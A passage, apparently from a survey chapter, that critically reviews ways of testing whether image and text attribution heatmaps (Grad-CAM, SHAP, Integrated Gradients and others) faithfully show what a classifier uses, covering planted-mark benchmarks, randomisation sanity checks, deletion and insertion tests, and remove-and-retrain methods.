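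Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, published in 2025, used a similar test on Grad-CAM and its relatives. They trained an ImageNet network whose connections from the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels were permanently zero. It was still a reasonable classifier. The right class was among its top five guesses for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the restriction. The test images contained two objects of the same category, one in the part the network could use and one lower down. They measured

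unseen activity = 100 · ‖map in the bottom strip‖ / ‖whole map‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares.

| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

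Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map, which would score about 49. The square roots make the other errors look larger than they are; Grad-CAM's 22.7, for example, corresponds to about 5% of the map's squared intensity. The images were also a hard case, because each had an object of the predicted class in the unseen strip.

The error comes from averaging. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single number, the average of the gradient over all positions. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 2 at a position the classifier uses and 3 at a position it can't use. The gradients are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM therefore gives (1, 1.5), which makes the position the classifier can't use the brighter one. HiResCAM multiplies the gradient and activation at each position, which gives (2, 0).

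Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that for a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image has some activity, even in a region the network can't use. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, but the experiment does. However, if a network averages each feature map and feeds the averages to a final linear layer, the gradient is the same at every position, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it.

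### Planted marks

If a network has access to the whole image, the researcher has to leave it only one useful thing to learn. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this with photographs of birds. They took pairs of species, kept each label with probability *r* and flipped it otherwise. Then they altered every image whose new label was positive, for example by adding a watermark, blurring the edges or darkening the centre. A classifier that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most

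max(*r*, 1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.5, the bird carries no information about the label. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them classified more than 95% of test images correctly. Random guessing would do that well on 200 test images less than once in 10⁴⁰ tries, so these networks must have used the altered region.

For each map, they calculated the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell where the alteration could appear. They counted every possible position of the watermark, because a network can also treat a missing watermark as evidence for the negative class. They expected nearly 100%, but none of the five methods consistently came close. The methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, so pixels there received roughly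 three times as much attribution as pixels elsewhere.

This measure can make a useful map look poor, because small values spread over many pixels add up. Suppose the region covers a tenth of the image and each of its pixels gets five times as much attribution as a pixel elsewhere. Most readers would easily find the region, but it would hold only 36% of the total attribution.

The networks must have relied more on the alteration as they became more accurate during training, but attribution to it rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. For other combinations of method and alteration, the rise was slight or noisy. The maps also showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME can test the effect of covering a watermark, but it can't add one to an image that has none.

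Zhou and colleagues then let the birds become informative again by raising *r*. For a perfect classifier, they worked out how two-player Shapley values would divide the accuracy between the altered region and the rest of the image. The altered region should get a share of at least

1.5 − *r*

which falls from 1 at *r* = 0.5 to 0.5 at *r* = 1. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as expected, but its shares for other alterations did not. The comparison is loose, however, because the formula divides accuracy over a dataset and a heatmap divides the score for one image.

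A similar test on text used beer reviews with random labels. Every article was changed to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Because the labels were otherwise random, the classifier had to be using the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. Yet the articles got only 8.6% of the attention weight, little more than their 7.9% share of the words. Classifiers with a separate selector did much better, and the selector picked almost only articles. They did worse when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, and the selector sometimes picked those too.

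### Does accuracy prove reliance?

High accuracy proves that a network uses a planted feature only if nothing else could produce that accuracy. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained networks on images constructed so that the relative importance of their features was supposed to be known. Some attribution methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that when the background perfectly predicts the label, a network can ignore an object that also predicts it. The expected credit for the object may then be wrong.

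Zhou and colleagues make the same objection to a later test with dogs and birds. Its designers took a network's high accuracy on backgrounds alone as proof that its heatmaps should highlight only the background. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same images, it could also classify the animals without the background, so its accuracy didn't show whether it used the animal or the background in a normal photograph.

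Randomising the labels closes this gap, but it doesn't prove Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that all of the accuracy above chance comes from the altered region. A dark centre could mean either that the photograph was altered or that the bird is dark, and a network might compare the centre with the unaltered edges to distinguish the two. The edges would then work like the noise-cancelling corner patch in the X-ray example, and a faithful map could highlight them. This is much less of a problem for a watermark, which is recognisable by itself.

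A more direct check is to add the mark and see what the network does. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance this way. For a mark that accompanied class *j* in training, they define

spurious score = P( the network predicts *j* with the mark added, given that it did not predict *j* before )

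A network counted as relying on the mark if the measured value was above 0.85, and as normal if the value was below 0.1 for every mark and class. This check doesn't depend on accuracy and requires no heatmap, but it works only for marks someone has thought to test.

### A hospital tag and a false alarm

Adebayo and colleagues planted three features (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They then used structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look, to compare each heatmap with an ideal map that marked only the planted feature. Identical images score 1. The comparison is most informative when it includes normal networks given the same tagged images.

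| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, network relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, network relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps matched the tag best both when the network relied on the tag and when it did not. With the plain gradient, the normal dog network's maps matched the tag better than those of the network that relied on it. Anyone who saw only the maps could easily conclude that the wrong network relied on the tag.

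Some of this attribution may be warranted, as in Clark and colleagues' experiment with watermarked cats and dogs. When a tag appears, a normal network's scores may change even though its label rarely does.

The heatmaps revealed reliance on visible tags and stripes, but all four methods struggled to reveal reliance on the blurred background, even though Adebayo and colleagues knew what to look for.

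They also examined maps for images without any mark, to imitate a user who doesn't know the mark exists, and these maps showed no clear sign of the problem. This limits how useful heatmaps are, but it isn't necessarily a failure of faithfulness, because a map of an unmarked X-ray can be accurate without showing a mark.

Their experiment tested usefulness directly by asking 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted mark was 4 when participants saw no explanation. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible marks. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure because participants did not clearly reject the classifier, but the maps did make people somewhat more cautious. The only group with a median below 3 had been warned and saw results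 from TCAV instead of heatmaps. TCAV tests a network's dependence on concepts chosen in advance.

A heatmap can contain information that people don't see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier, in place of a human reader, to tell from an explanation whether the explained network relied on a planted mark. They trained 100 networks with each mark and 100 without it, and kept 30 of each for testing. On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right for 80% of heatmaps when the mark was a square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It was often right even when the explained picture had no mark, as long as the picture belonged to the class that the mark had accompanied.

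Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in structural similarity. In a toy example with a planted stripe, an ideal heatmap scored 1.000 against the known answer, and a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965. Their classifier separated the two more clearly, with an accuracy of 82% for the ideal heatmap and 51% for the noise. However, a high accuracy shows only that the heatmaps of the two kinds of network differ, not that either set is correct. The classifier also learns from 140 labelled networks, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

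### Synthetic images and "explanatory inversion"

Some benchmarks draw the whole image from scratch or combine simple elements. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded scenes from *Where's Waldo?* The network must name the shape, and some shapes are very small, which makes them hard for methods with coarse maps. Because the scene doesn't predict the class, the benchmark treats the whole shape as the correct answer for the heatmap. This is a reasonable assumption, but a network could recognise a square from one corner, and a faithful map of that corner would overlap little with the whole shape.

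Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, used synthetic data to test for a fault they call explanatory inversion, in which an explanation rationalises the model's output instead of tracing how the input produced it. They trained a network to tell circles from squares, then added a bright pixel to the corner of every square only at test time. They argue that a good explanation should not credit the pixel, since it played no part in training.

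Their inversion score combines two quantities. *R* is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when that feature is perturbed. *F* averages how much the output changes when each feature is masked, weighted by the attributions. The score is

*IS* = √( [ *R*² + (1 − *F*)² ] / 2 )

and lower is better.

| Method, on circles and squares | Without the bright pixel | With the bright pixel |
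|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 46.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 53.8% | 62.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 44.0% | 54.4% |
| Occlusion | 45.6% | 58.4% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that every method they tested suffers from explanatory inversion, on tables, text and images. But the score penalises correct explanations too. For example, if *f* = ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is zero, nearly everyone would accept the attribution (½, ½). When *x*₁ changes, its attribution and the output change by the same amount, so *R* is 1. Masking either feature changes the output by ½, so *F* is ½. The inversion score is then 0.79, far worse than any result in the table.

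The bright pixel is also unlikely to mislead occlusion. It correlates with the label only across the set of test images, and occlusion works with one image at a time, so it has no access to that correlation. If hiding the pixel leaves the score unchanged, occlusion gives it zero credit. If occlusion does give it credit, the network must have responded to the pixel, which nothing in training prevented. The credit would then be accurate, even if the response is undesirable.

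The tables give somewhat better evidence, because Tan and colleagues knew the formula behind the data. When they made an uninformative column track the answer at test time, the attributions' agreement with the informative columns fell by 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points, from starting values between 86% and 91%. The drop is modest, and interpreting it again requires assuming that the trained models used only the informative columns.

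### Replacing what the network has learned

A different kind of test changes the network and checks whether the map changes too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) destroyed what a trained network had learned by replacing its weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the training images, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

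The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed no matter how many layers were random, and their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector. The signed values of Integrated Gradients lost their original ranking almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the outline of a bird remained visible long afterwards because the method multiplies by the input.

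If a map stays the same when all the network's weights are randomized, it can't be showing what the network learned from its data. Such a map is useless for debugging, however sensible it looks. Guided Backprop's good match with the planted hospital tag is therefore weak evidence that the method shows what the network uses, because a method that draws visible edges will find a visible tag whether or not the network relies on it.

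Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Grad-CAM passes, yet it highlights regions that a network can't use. A map of random noise would pass even more convincingly, because it changes every time it is generated. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), which identifies trees from photographs of their bark, uses the test appropriately. Its Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform when the network's upper layers were randomized, and the paper correctly concludes that the maps depend on the learned weights. They could still misrepresent what the network uses.

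Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that the usual way of scoring the test actually rewards noise. Structural similarity between two maps *A* and *B* includes the factor

(2·cov(*A*, *B*) + *C*) / (var(*A*) + var(*B*) + *C*)

where *C* is a small constant. If the covariance can't be negative, the factor is lowest when it is zero, as it is for unrelated noise. Low similarity counts as a good result, so noisy gradient maps get an advantage. Guided Backprop did badly by this standard but clearly beat several gradient methods when Binder and colleagues compared maps with the effect of blurring patches.

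They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the network's upper layers are randomised. The network can be written as *g*(φ(*x*)), where φ is the lower layers and *g* is the randomised upper layers. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of *g* can make the score depend on it. A patch of plain lake surface that the lower layers ignore should therefore stay dark in the map. In networks with skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged, randomising a single layer may change the scores very little, so the map should stay similar too.

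The choice of images also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop both passed, highlighting the correct object and giving visibly different maps for a random network. This is one of the clearer successes for heatmaps, and it suggests that Guided Backprop's earlier failure was partly due to the images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. It adds that random weights may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, which alone would change the maps.

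Similarity after partial randomisation is therefore a poor way to rank methods, but a map that ignores the weights altogether still does not show what the classifier uses.

### Intervening inside a language model

Researchers can also measure a feature's effect by changing it inside a trained model, without planting anything. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe. Then they increased each of 116 features inside the language model and recorded how this changed how likely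 the model was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful".

With a linear probe, the size of a feature's attribution had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of its effect. With a non-linear probe, the correlation was 0.279. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157 respectively, and neither was significantly different from zero. On the non-linear probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with each other fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but their agreement was a poor guide to the effects.

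The experiment says less about SHAP than these numbers suggest, because SHAP explained the probe and the interventions acted on the language model. For a linear probe, SHAP is exact, so any mismatch must arise elsewhere. Averaging probably explains much of the failure on direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed attributions over many reviews, which for the linear probe gives

average attribution of feature *j* = *w*ⱼ · (average of *j* in the explained reviews − average of *j* in the background reviews)

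Both sets of reviews came from the same dataset, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign mostly due to chance. Without the averaging, the probe's weights *w*ⱼ had a correlation of 0.410 with direction. Attributions for single sentences also did better on direction than the averages did.

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP using edits with a known effect. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished changed features from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.520, barely better than guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that heatmaps detect a watermark's presence better than its absence.

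### From planted cues to natural ones

Most planted marks are easy to find. A hospital tag is small, sharp and confined to one place, and the researcher knows where to look. Natural cues can be spread over the whole image, like the sepia tint of the "retro" photographs, or consist of something missing. The poor results with blurred backgrounds suggest that heatmaps would do worse on such cues. Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alterations were, and no method reliably located the faint ones, which people most need help finding.

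Because their labels are random, networks trained with planted marks have only one useful cue, whereas an ordinary classifier may have several that can replace each other. A good result on a single planted mark therefore doesn't show how a method handles such redundancy, which made the OR classifier's maps hard to interpret.

Some planted tests are harder on heatmap methods than normal use is. Few photographs contain a second object of the predicted class where the network can't use it, and few networks learn from labels chosen at random. A method's average score on these tests is therefore a poor estimate of how often it will be wrong in a hospital.

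We can generalize a failure to other networks more confidently when we know its cause. Grad-CAM's formula includes averaging, so it can produce the same error on any network whose gradients differ from place to place. Successes depend more on the details, so Zhou and colleagues recommend that before examining the real classifier, developers train a similar network that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it. A team worried about hospital tags could plant one in its own X-rays, including faint versions and versions where the tag's absence is the clue. It should also run the method on a network that ignores the tag, because finding the tag is weak evidence if the method produces the same map for both networks.

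## Do deletion and insertion tests show that a heatmap is faithful?

Planted marks require a specially trained network, so researchers usually assess heatmaps of ordinary classifiers with deletion and insertion tests. These tests remove or restore parts of an image in the order the heatmap ranks them and track how the classifier's score changes. Researchers can run them on any classifier, but the result depends on more than the heatmap.

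### The procedure

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended an earlier test for binary images to colour photographs. It has four steps:

1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by their values in the heatmap.
2. Replace the top region with uninformative content and run the classifier again.
3. Replace the next region too, and continue until *L* regions are gone.
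4. Average the fall in the score over all the steps.

In symbols, the result is

AOPC = [ 1 / (*L* + 1) ] · Σ [ *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾) ], summed over *k* = 0, …, *L*

where *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image with its top *k* regions replaced. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and higher is better. Samek and colleagues filled regions of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours and stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. They averaged the results over 5,040 images from each of three collections and compared every method with a random order. On one collection of scenes, gradient maps did worse than the random order.

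Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two versions that most papers now use. Deletion removes pixels starting with the highest ranked and measures the area under the curve of the classifier's score, so lower is better. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so higher is better. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that used only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, which makes their results hard to compare.

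The earlier pneumonia classifier, whose three patches are a lesion, a hospital token and a laterality marker, is small enough to test by hand. We use the average score as we delete or insert patches instead of the area under the curve.

| Map and order | Deletion scores | Average | Insertion scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: lesion, token, marker | 1, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.35 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
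| Shapley: token, lesion, marker | 1, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0, 0.4, 1, 1 | 0.60 |

The occlusion map scores better on deletion, and the Shapley map scores better on insertion. Both tests use only the ranking, so the map (100, 2, 1) would score the same as the occlusion map (0.6, 0.4, 0). They also sample very little of the classifier's behaviour. With 196 patches, one deletion test runs the classifier on 197 of the 2¹⁹⁶ possible masked images.

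*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts with images close to the original, whereas insertion starts with images far from it. The paper also finds that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, and gives this as a reason for RISE's good insertion results. A method's rank can therefore depend on how sharp or spread out its maps are.

### Using masks to grade masks

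Occlusion, LIME and RISE make heatmaps by masking parts of the image, and deletion tests also use masking to score them. If the test fills the masked parts the same way the method did, the heatmap and the test can share an error.

For the earlier classifier that reacts to hard edges, occlusion with black squares ranked a rib above the lesion. In a deletion test with black squares, covering the rib first lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4, while covering the lesion first lowers it only to 0.5. The map with the rib on top therefore scores better on this test, although the rib's content makes no difference. With white squares, the map and the test both rank the lesion first.

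The test also favours some methods that don't use masks. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, a map gets the best possible result if its attributions always add up to the change in score when features move to the baseline. Maps that describe small changes to the input have no such advantage. For example, if *f* = *x*₁ + 5*x*₂, the input is (10, 1) and the baseline is zero, the gradient is (1, 5). It ranks *x*₂ first, and a small increase in *x*₂ does raise the score five times as much as an equal increase in *x*₁. But removing *x*₁ lowers the score by 10 and removing *x*₂ by only 5, so the gradient does worse on the deletion test. In experiments with linear models, Iselborn and colleagues found that the gradient did little better than random numbers, even though it describes such models exactly.

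A tester can find a removal order that does well on the deletion test without using an explanation method. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues cite earlier work that searched directly for the order with the best deletion result. Such an order correctly shows which squares lower the network's score fastest when removed. But if the network reacts strongly to particular arrangements of removed squares, the search will find those arrangements regardless of what they cover in the image.

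### Black patches on breast scans

The breast MRI study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* measured how much the removal rule matters. It used a transformer to classify scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". The study applied seven heatmap methods to 116 test scans and removed patches in four ways. Three filled the patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, needed no fill because it stopped the transformer from attending to the removed patches.

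The table gives deletion results for a random order and three of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout is attention rollout with the attention weighted by gradients for one class.

| Deletion (lower is better) | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
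| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM beats the random order by only 0.008 with black patches, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The same maps beat the random order by 0.176 with attention masking, and the intervals are far apart.

The likely reason is that black patches ruin the prediction wherever they are placed. The study's "black" was ten standard deviations below the average intensity, darker than anything in the test scans. If the network gave the same three probabilities for every image, its average confidence over the three classes would be exactly 1/3. All the results with black patches are close to that, between 0.346 and 0.358, so the network probably stops responding to the scan after the first few patches, too early for a good order to score better than a bad one. Under attention masking, confidence falls slowly when patches are removed at random,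 so a good order can score noticeably better.

The study attributes the weak results with painted patches to their unnatural look. That fits the results for black patches but can't be the full explanation, because white patches were just as far outside the normal range and still separated Grad-CAM from the random order. A wide gap under attention masking proves only that the order matters under that rule, not that masking is the right test.

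The study stresses that rankings change with the removal rule. The top-ranked method does change, but Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout have overlapping intervals under all four rules, so their swaps may be chance. More surprisingly, Grad-CAM does clearly better than HiResCAM under attention masking, even though HiResCAM made no errors and Grad-CAM made many in the experiments with networks that couldn't use part of the image. The networks and tasks were different, but a good deletion result evidently doesn't show that a method is free of a known error.

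### Maps of one class and maps of all classes

Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, while attention rollout makes one map per image. Comparing them with a deletion test is unfair, because the test tracks the score of a single class. Suppose one patch of a scan supports "malignant" and another supports "benign". A map for "malignant" can rank the first patch at the top and the second at the bottom. A map of everything the network attended to would rank both highly, and deleting the second patch would raise the "malignant" score. This map would get a worse result even if it correctly showed where the network attended.

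*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* therefore made class-independent versions of the class-specific methods by using absolute gradients and averaging the maps over the three classes. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion result worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512. Attention rollout scored 0.413, and the last layer's attention alone scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's lead seems to come from computing its map for the same class that the test tracks. Some of the decline may come from the averaging itself, which can blur a good map, and the study doesn't claim that its conversion is the best.

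The study used one task and one network, which classified only 57% of test scans correctly. The ranking of methods may be different for a better classifier, though low accuracy doesn't invalidate a test of faithfulness.

### The same test on different classes and models

The values that replace deleted inputs can look like evidence for one of the classes. For example, if a classifier has learned that a flat signal means "no fault", replacing values with zero will lower the score for "fault" and raise the score for "no fault", whether or not the heatmap is right. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, studied this effect with classifiers of sensor signals.

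They ran each test in both directions and took the difference:

*DS* = average over the steps of [ score with the least important removed first − score with the most important removed first ]

A perfect map's *DS* approaches 1, and a map no better than chance gets about 0. If a method averages 1 on one class and 0 on the other, and the classes are the same size, its overall *DS* is 0.5. That looks respectable, although the test did not distinguish its maps from chance on half the data. Baer and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty of half the difference between the two class averages, here 0.5, which reduces the score to 0.

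Across four datasets, two networks and five attribution methods, the removal rules with the best average results often had the largest differences between classes, so choosing a rule by its average can make those differences worse. Baer and colleagues expect similar effects in images. The brain scans that Sridhar and colleagues masked are probably an example, because covering patches pushed predictions towards "healthy". A deletion test could hardly lower the score of a scan that the network already classified as healthy, however good the heatmap was.

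Removing information doesn't always turn one class into another. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) make this point in *Robust Infidelity*, where classifiers label Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. Deleting the most important words from a polite comment can't make it toxic. Their test masks words from the top of the ranking until the label changes, and a text whose label never changes gets the worst possible result.

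Two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, performed almost equally well on the task, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances both kinds of error) of 90.3 and 90.7. When Crothers and colleagues explained both with Integrated Gradients, BERT's explanations scored 30.4 out of 100 for fidelity and RoBERTa's scored 11.8. This was mainly because removing words never changed RoBERTa's label for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. RoBERTa may just be less sensitive to missing words, which is normally desirable, rather than harder to explain.

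The score doesn't fall steadily as more words are masked. For a film review that began "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking the three top-ranked words lowered the probability of "positive" from 99.1% to 71.7%, but masking two more raised it to 94.8%.

Even without such odd behaviour, deletion results from different classifiers aren't comparable. The Shapley map (1/2, 1/2) is correct for both the two-patch OR and AND classifiers. Deleting the patches one at a time gives scores of 1, 1 and 0 under OR and 1, 0 and 0 under AND, so the averages are 0.67 and 0.33. For each classifier, both deletion orders give the same scores, so no other map could do better or worse. Crothers and colleagues conclude that masking tests can compare explanations of one model but shouldn't be used to judge which of two models is more interpretable.

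### Images that disagree about the best method

Suppose a hospital tests several heatmap methods on 100 images and plans to use the winner on the next patient. This makes sense only if different images favour the same method. Tomsett and colleagues measured this by treating each image as a judge who ranks the methods, and calculating how well the judges agree:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

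This statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when the ranking is the same for every image and about 0 when the rankings are random. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.65 means the rankings are unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the tests they examined would not rank methods consistently on new images.

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to raise the agreement by changing the classifier. They trained networks on both masked and ordinary images, with a loss function that discourages overconfidence, and compared 12 heatmap methods. For photographs of cars, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 on a test that hides the highlighted region but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 on one that hides everything else. Across all five datasets and eight tests, alpha rose by about 0.07 on average. In a deletion test of four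 masking methods on photographs of birds, RISE ranked first for about 60% of images with ordinary training and over 80% with the new training.

These gains apply to the retrained networks, so they don't make a test more reliable for a classifier that is already in use. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) notes that a reliable test can still be invalid, and a test that always ranked the smoothest map first would have an excellent alpha. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the test is flawed, since one method may really be better for some images and another for others. But then a method's average rank is a poor guide to how well it will explain the next patient's image.

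### Retraining after removal

If a classifier handles masked images badly, we could train a new one on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester makes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy counts as a good result for the heatmaps.

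When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels of ImageNet photographs at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held plenty of information, so the original network failed mostly because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

They also built a small dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and ranked those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so this worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they started removing the informative ones. When they applied ROAR to photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much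 better.

But ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the classifier that the heatmaps explain. Suppose the original classifier uses only the hospital token and its heatmaps correctly mark it. The new network never sees the token and can learn to use lesions instead. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the faithful maps a poor result. Maps that also wrongly marked the lesions would do better. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is different and that redundant features can hide a good ranking. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels informed the original model. It is better evidence that those pixels contained information about the label, which the original model may have predicted in another way.

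Cai and colleagues also distinguish what a model uses from what the data contain, and they identify a further problem with negative attributions. A pixel on an object can raise the object's logit but raise the logits of other classes more, which lowers the object's probability and gives the pixel a negative attribution. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so these pixels remain and can reveal the object's shape to the new network.

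As a remedy, Cai and colleagues keep the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and count high accuracy as good. The version that needs the least compute retrains only the network's final layer, which stays closer to the original classifier. On three small image datasets, ROAR had ranked the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all below random, while the new tests ranked Integrated Gradients first. They take this as support for the new tests because theory favours Integrated Gradients, but this reasoning is circular, since the tests are supposed to show which method is best. Integrated Gradients also did hardly better than random on one ImageNet transformer, and Cai and colleagues attribute this to the method, not the test.

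### What the shape of a mask gives away

A retrained network can learn from where pixels are missing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so ROAR removes it. The retrained network then classifies every image correctly from the position of the hole. Because accuracy doesn't fall, the good heatmap gets the worst possible result.

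They express this with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing tells us about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the shape of the mask and *x*′ the image after filling. Then

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*x*′; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* | *x*′)

The left side is what a new network can learn about the class. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels add once we know the mask, and the test should measure only this. In the example it is 0, because only plain background remains. The second term is the information the mask alone gives about the class. Here it is 1 bit, enough to tell left from right. The last term is what the mask would add once we have seen the filled image. With a recognisable fill such as solid grey, the mask is visible in the image, so this term is 0 and does not cancel the 1 bit that the mask leaks.

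Rong and colleagues therefore try to hide which pixels were removed. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Earlier tests often ranked methods differently depending on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first, and ROAD's replacement method made the two rankings much more consistent. Skipping the retraining also changed the results little. This saves up to 99% of the computation and allows the test to use the original classifier.

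Consistent rankings can still be wrong. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished heatmaps without using the classifier or the data. This can't add information about the classifier, yet it often improved the ROAR results. They attribute the improvement to ROAR giving better scores to blurry masks, and they found the same pattern with ROAD. One likely reason is that scattered holes are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, while a solid hole removes everything in an area. Removing a solid area may be a sensible way to delete information, but a method shouldn't be rated as more faithful because its maps are smooth.

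A mask that leaks information about the class biases the two kinds of retraining test in opposite directions. If the test removes the important pixels, the leak keeps accuracy up and makes a good map look bad. Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the important pixels instead, but then the leak makes a bad map look good.

### Pixels that work as a code

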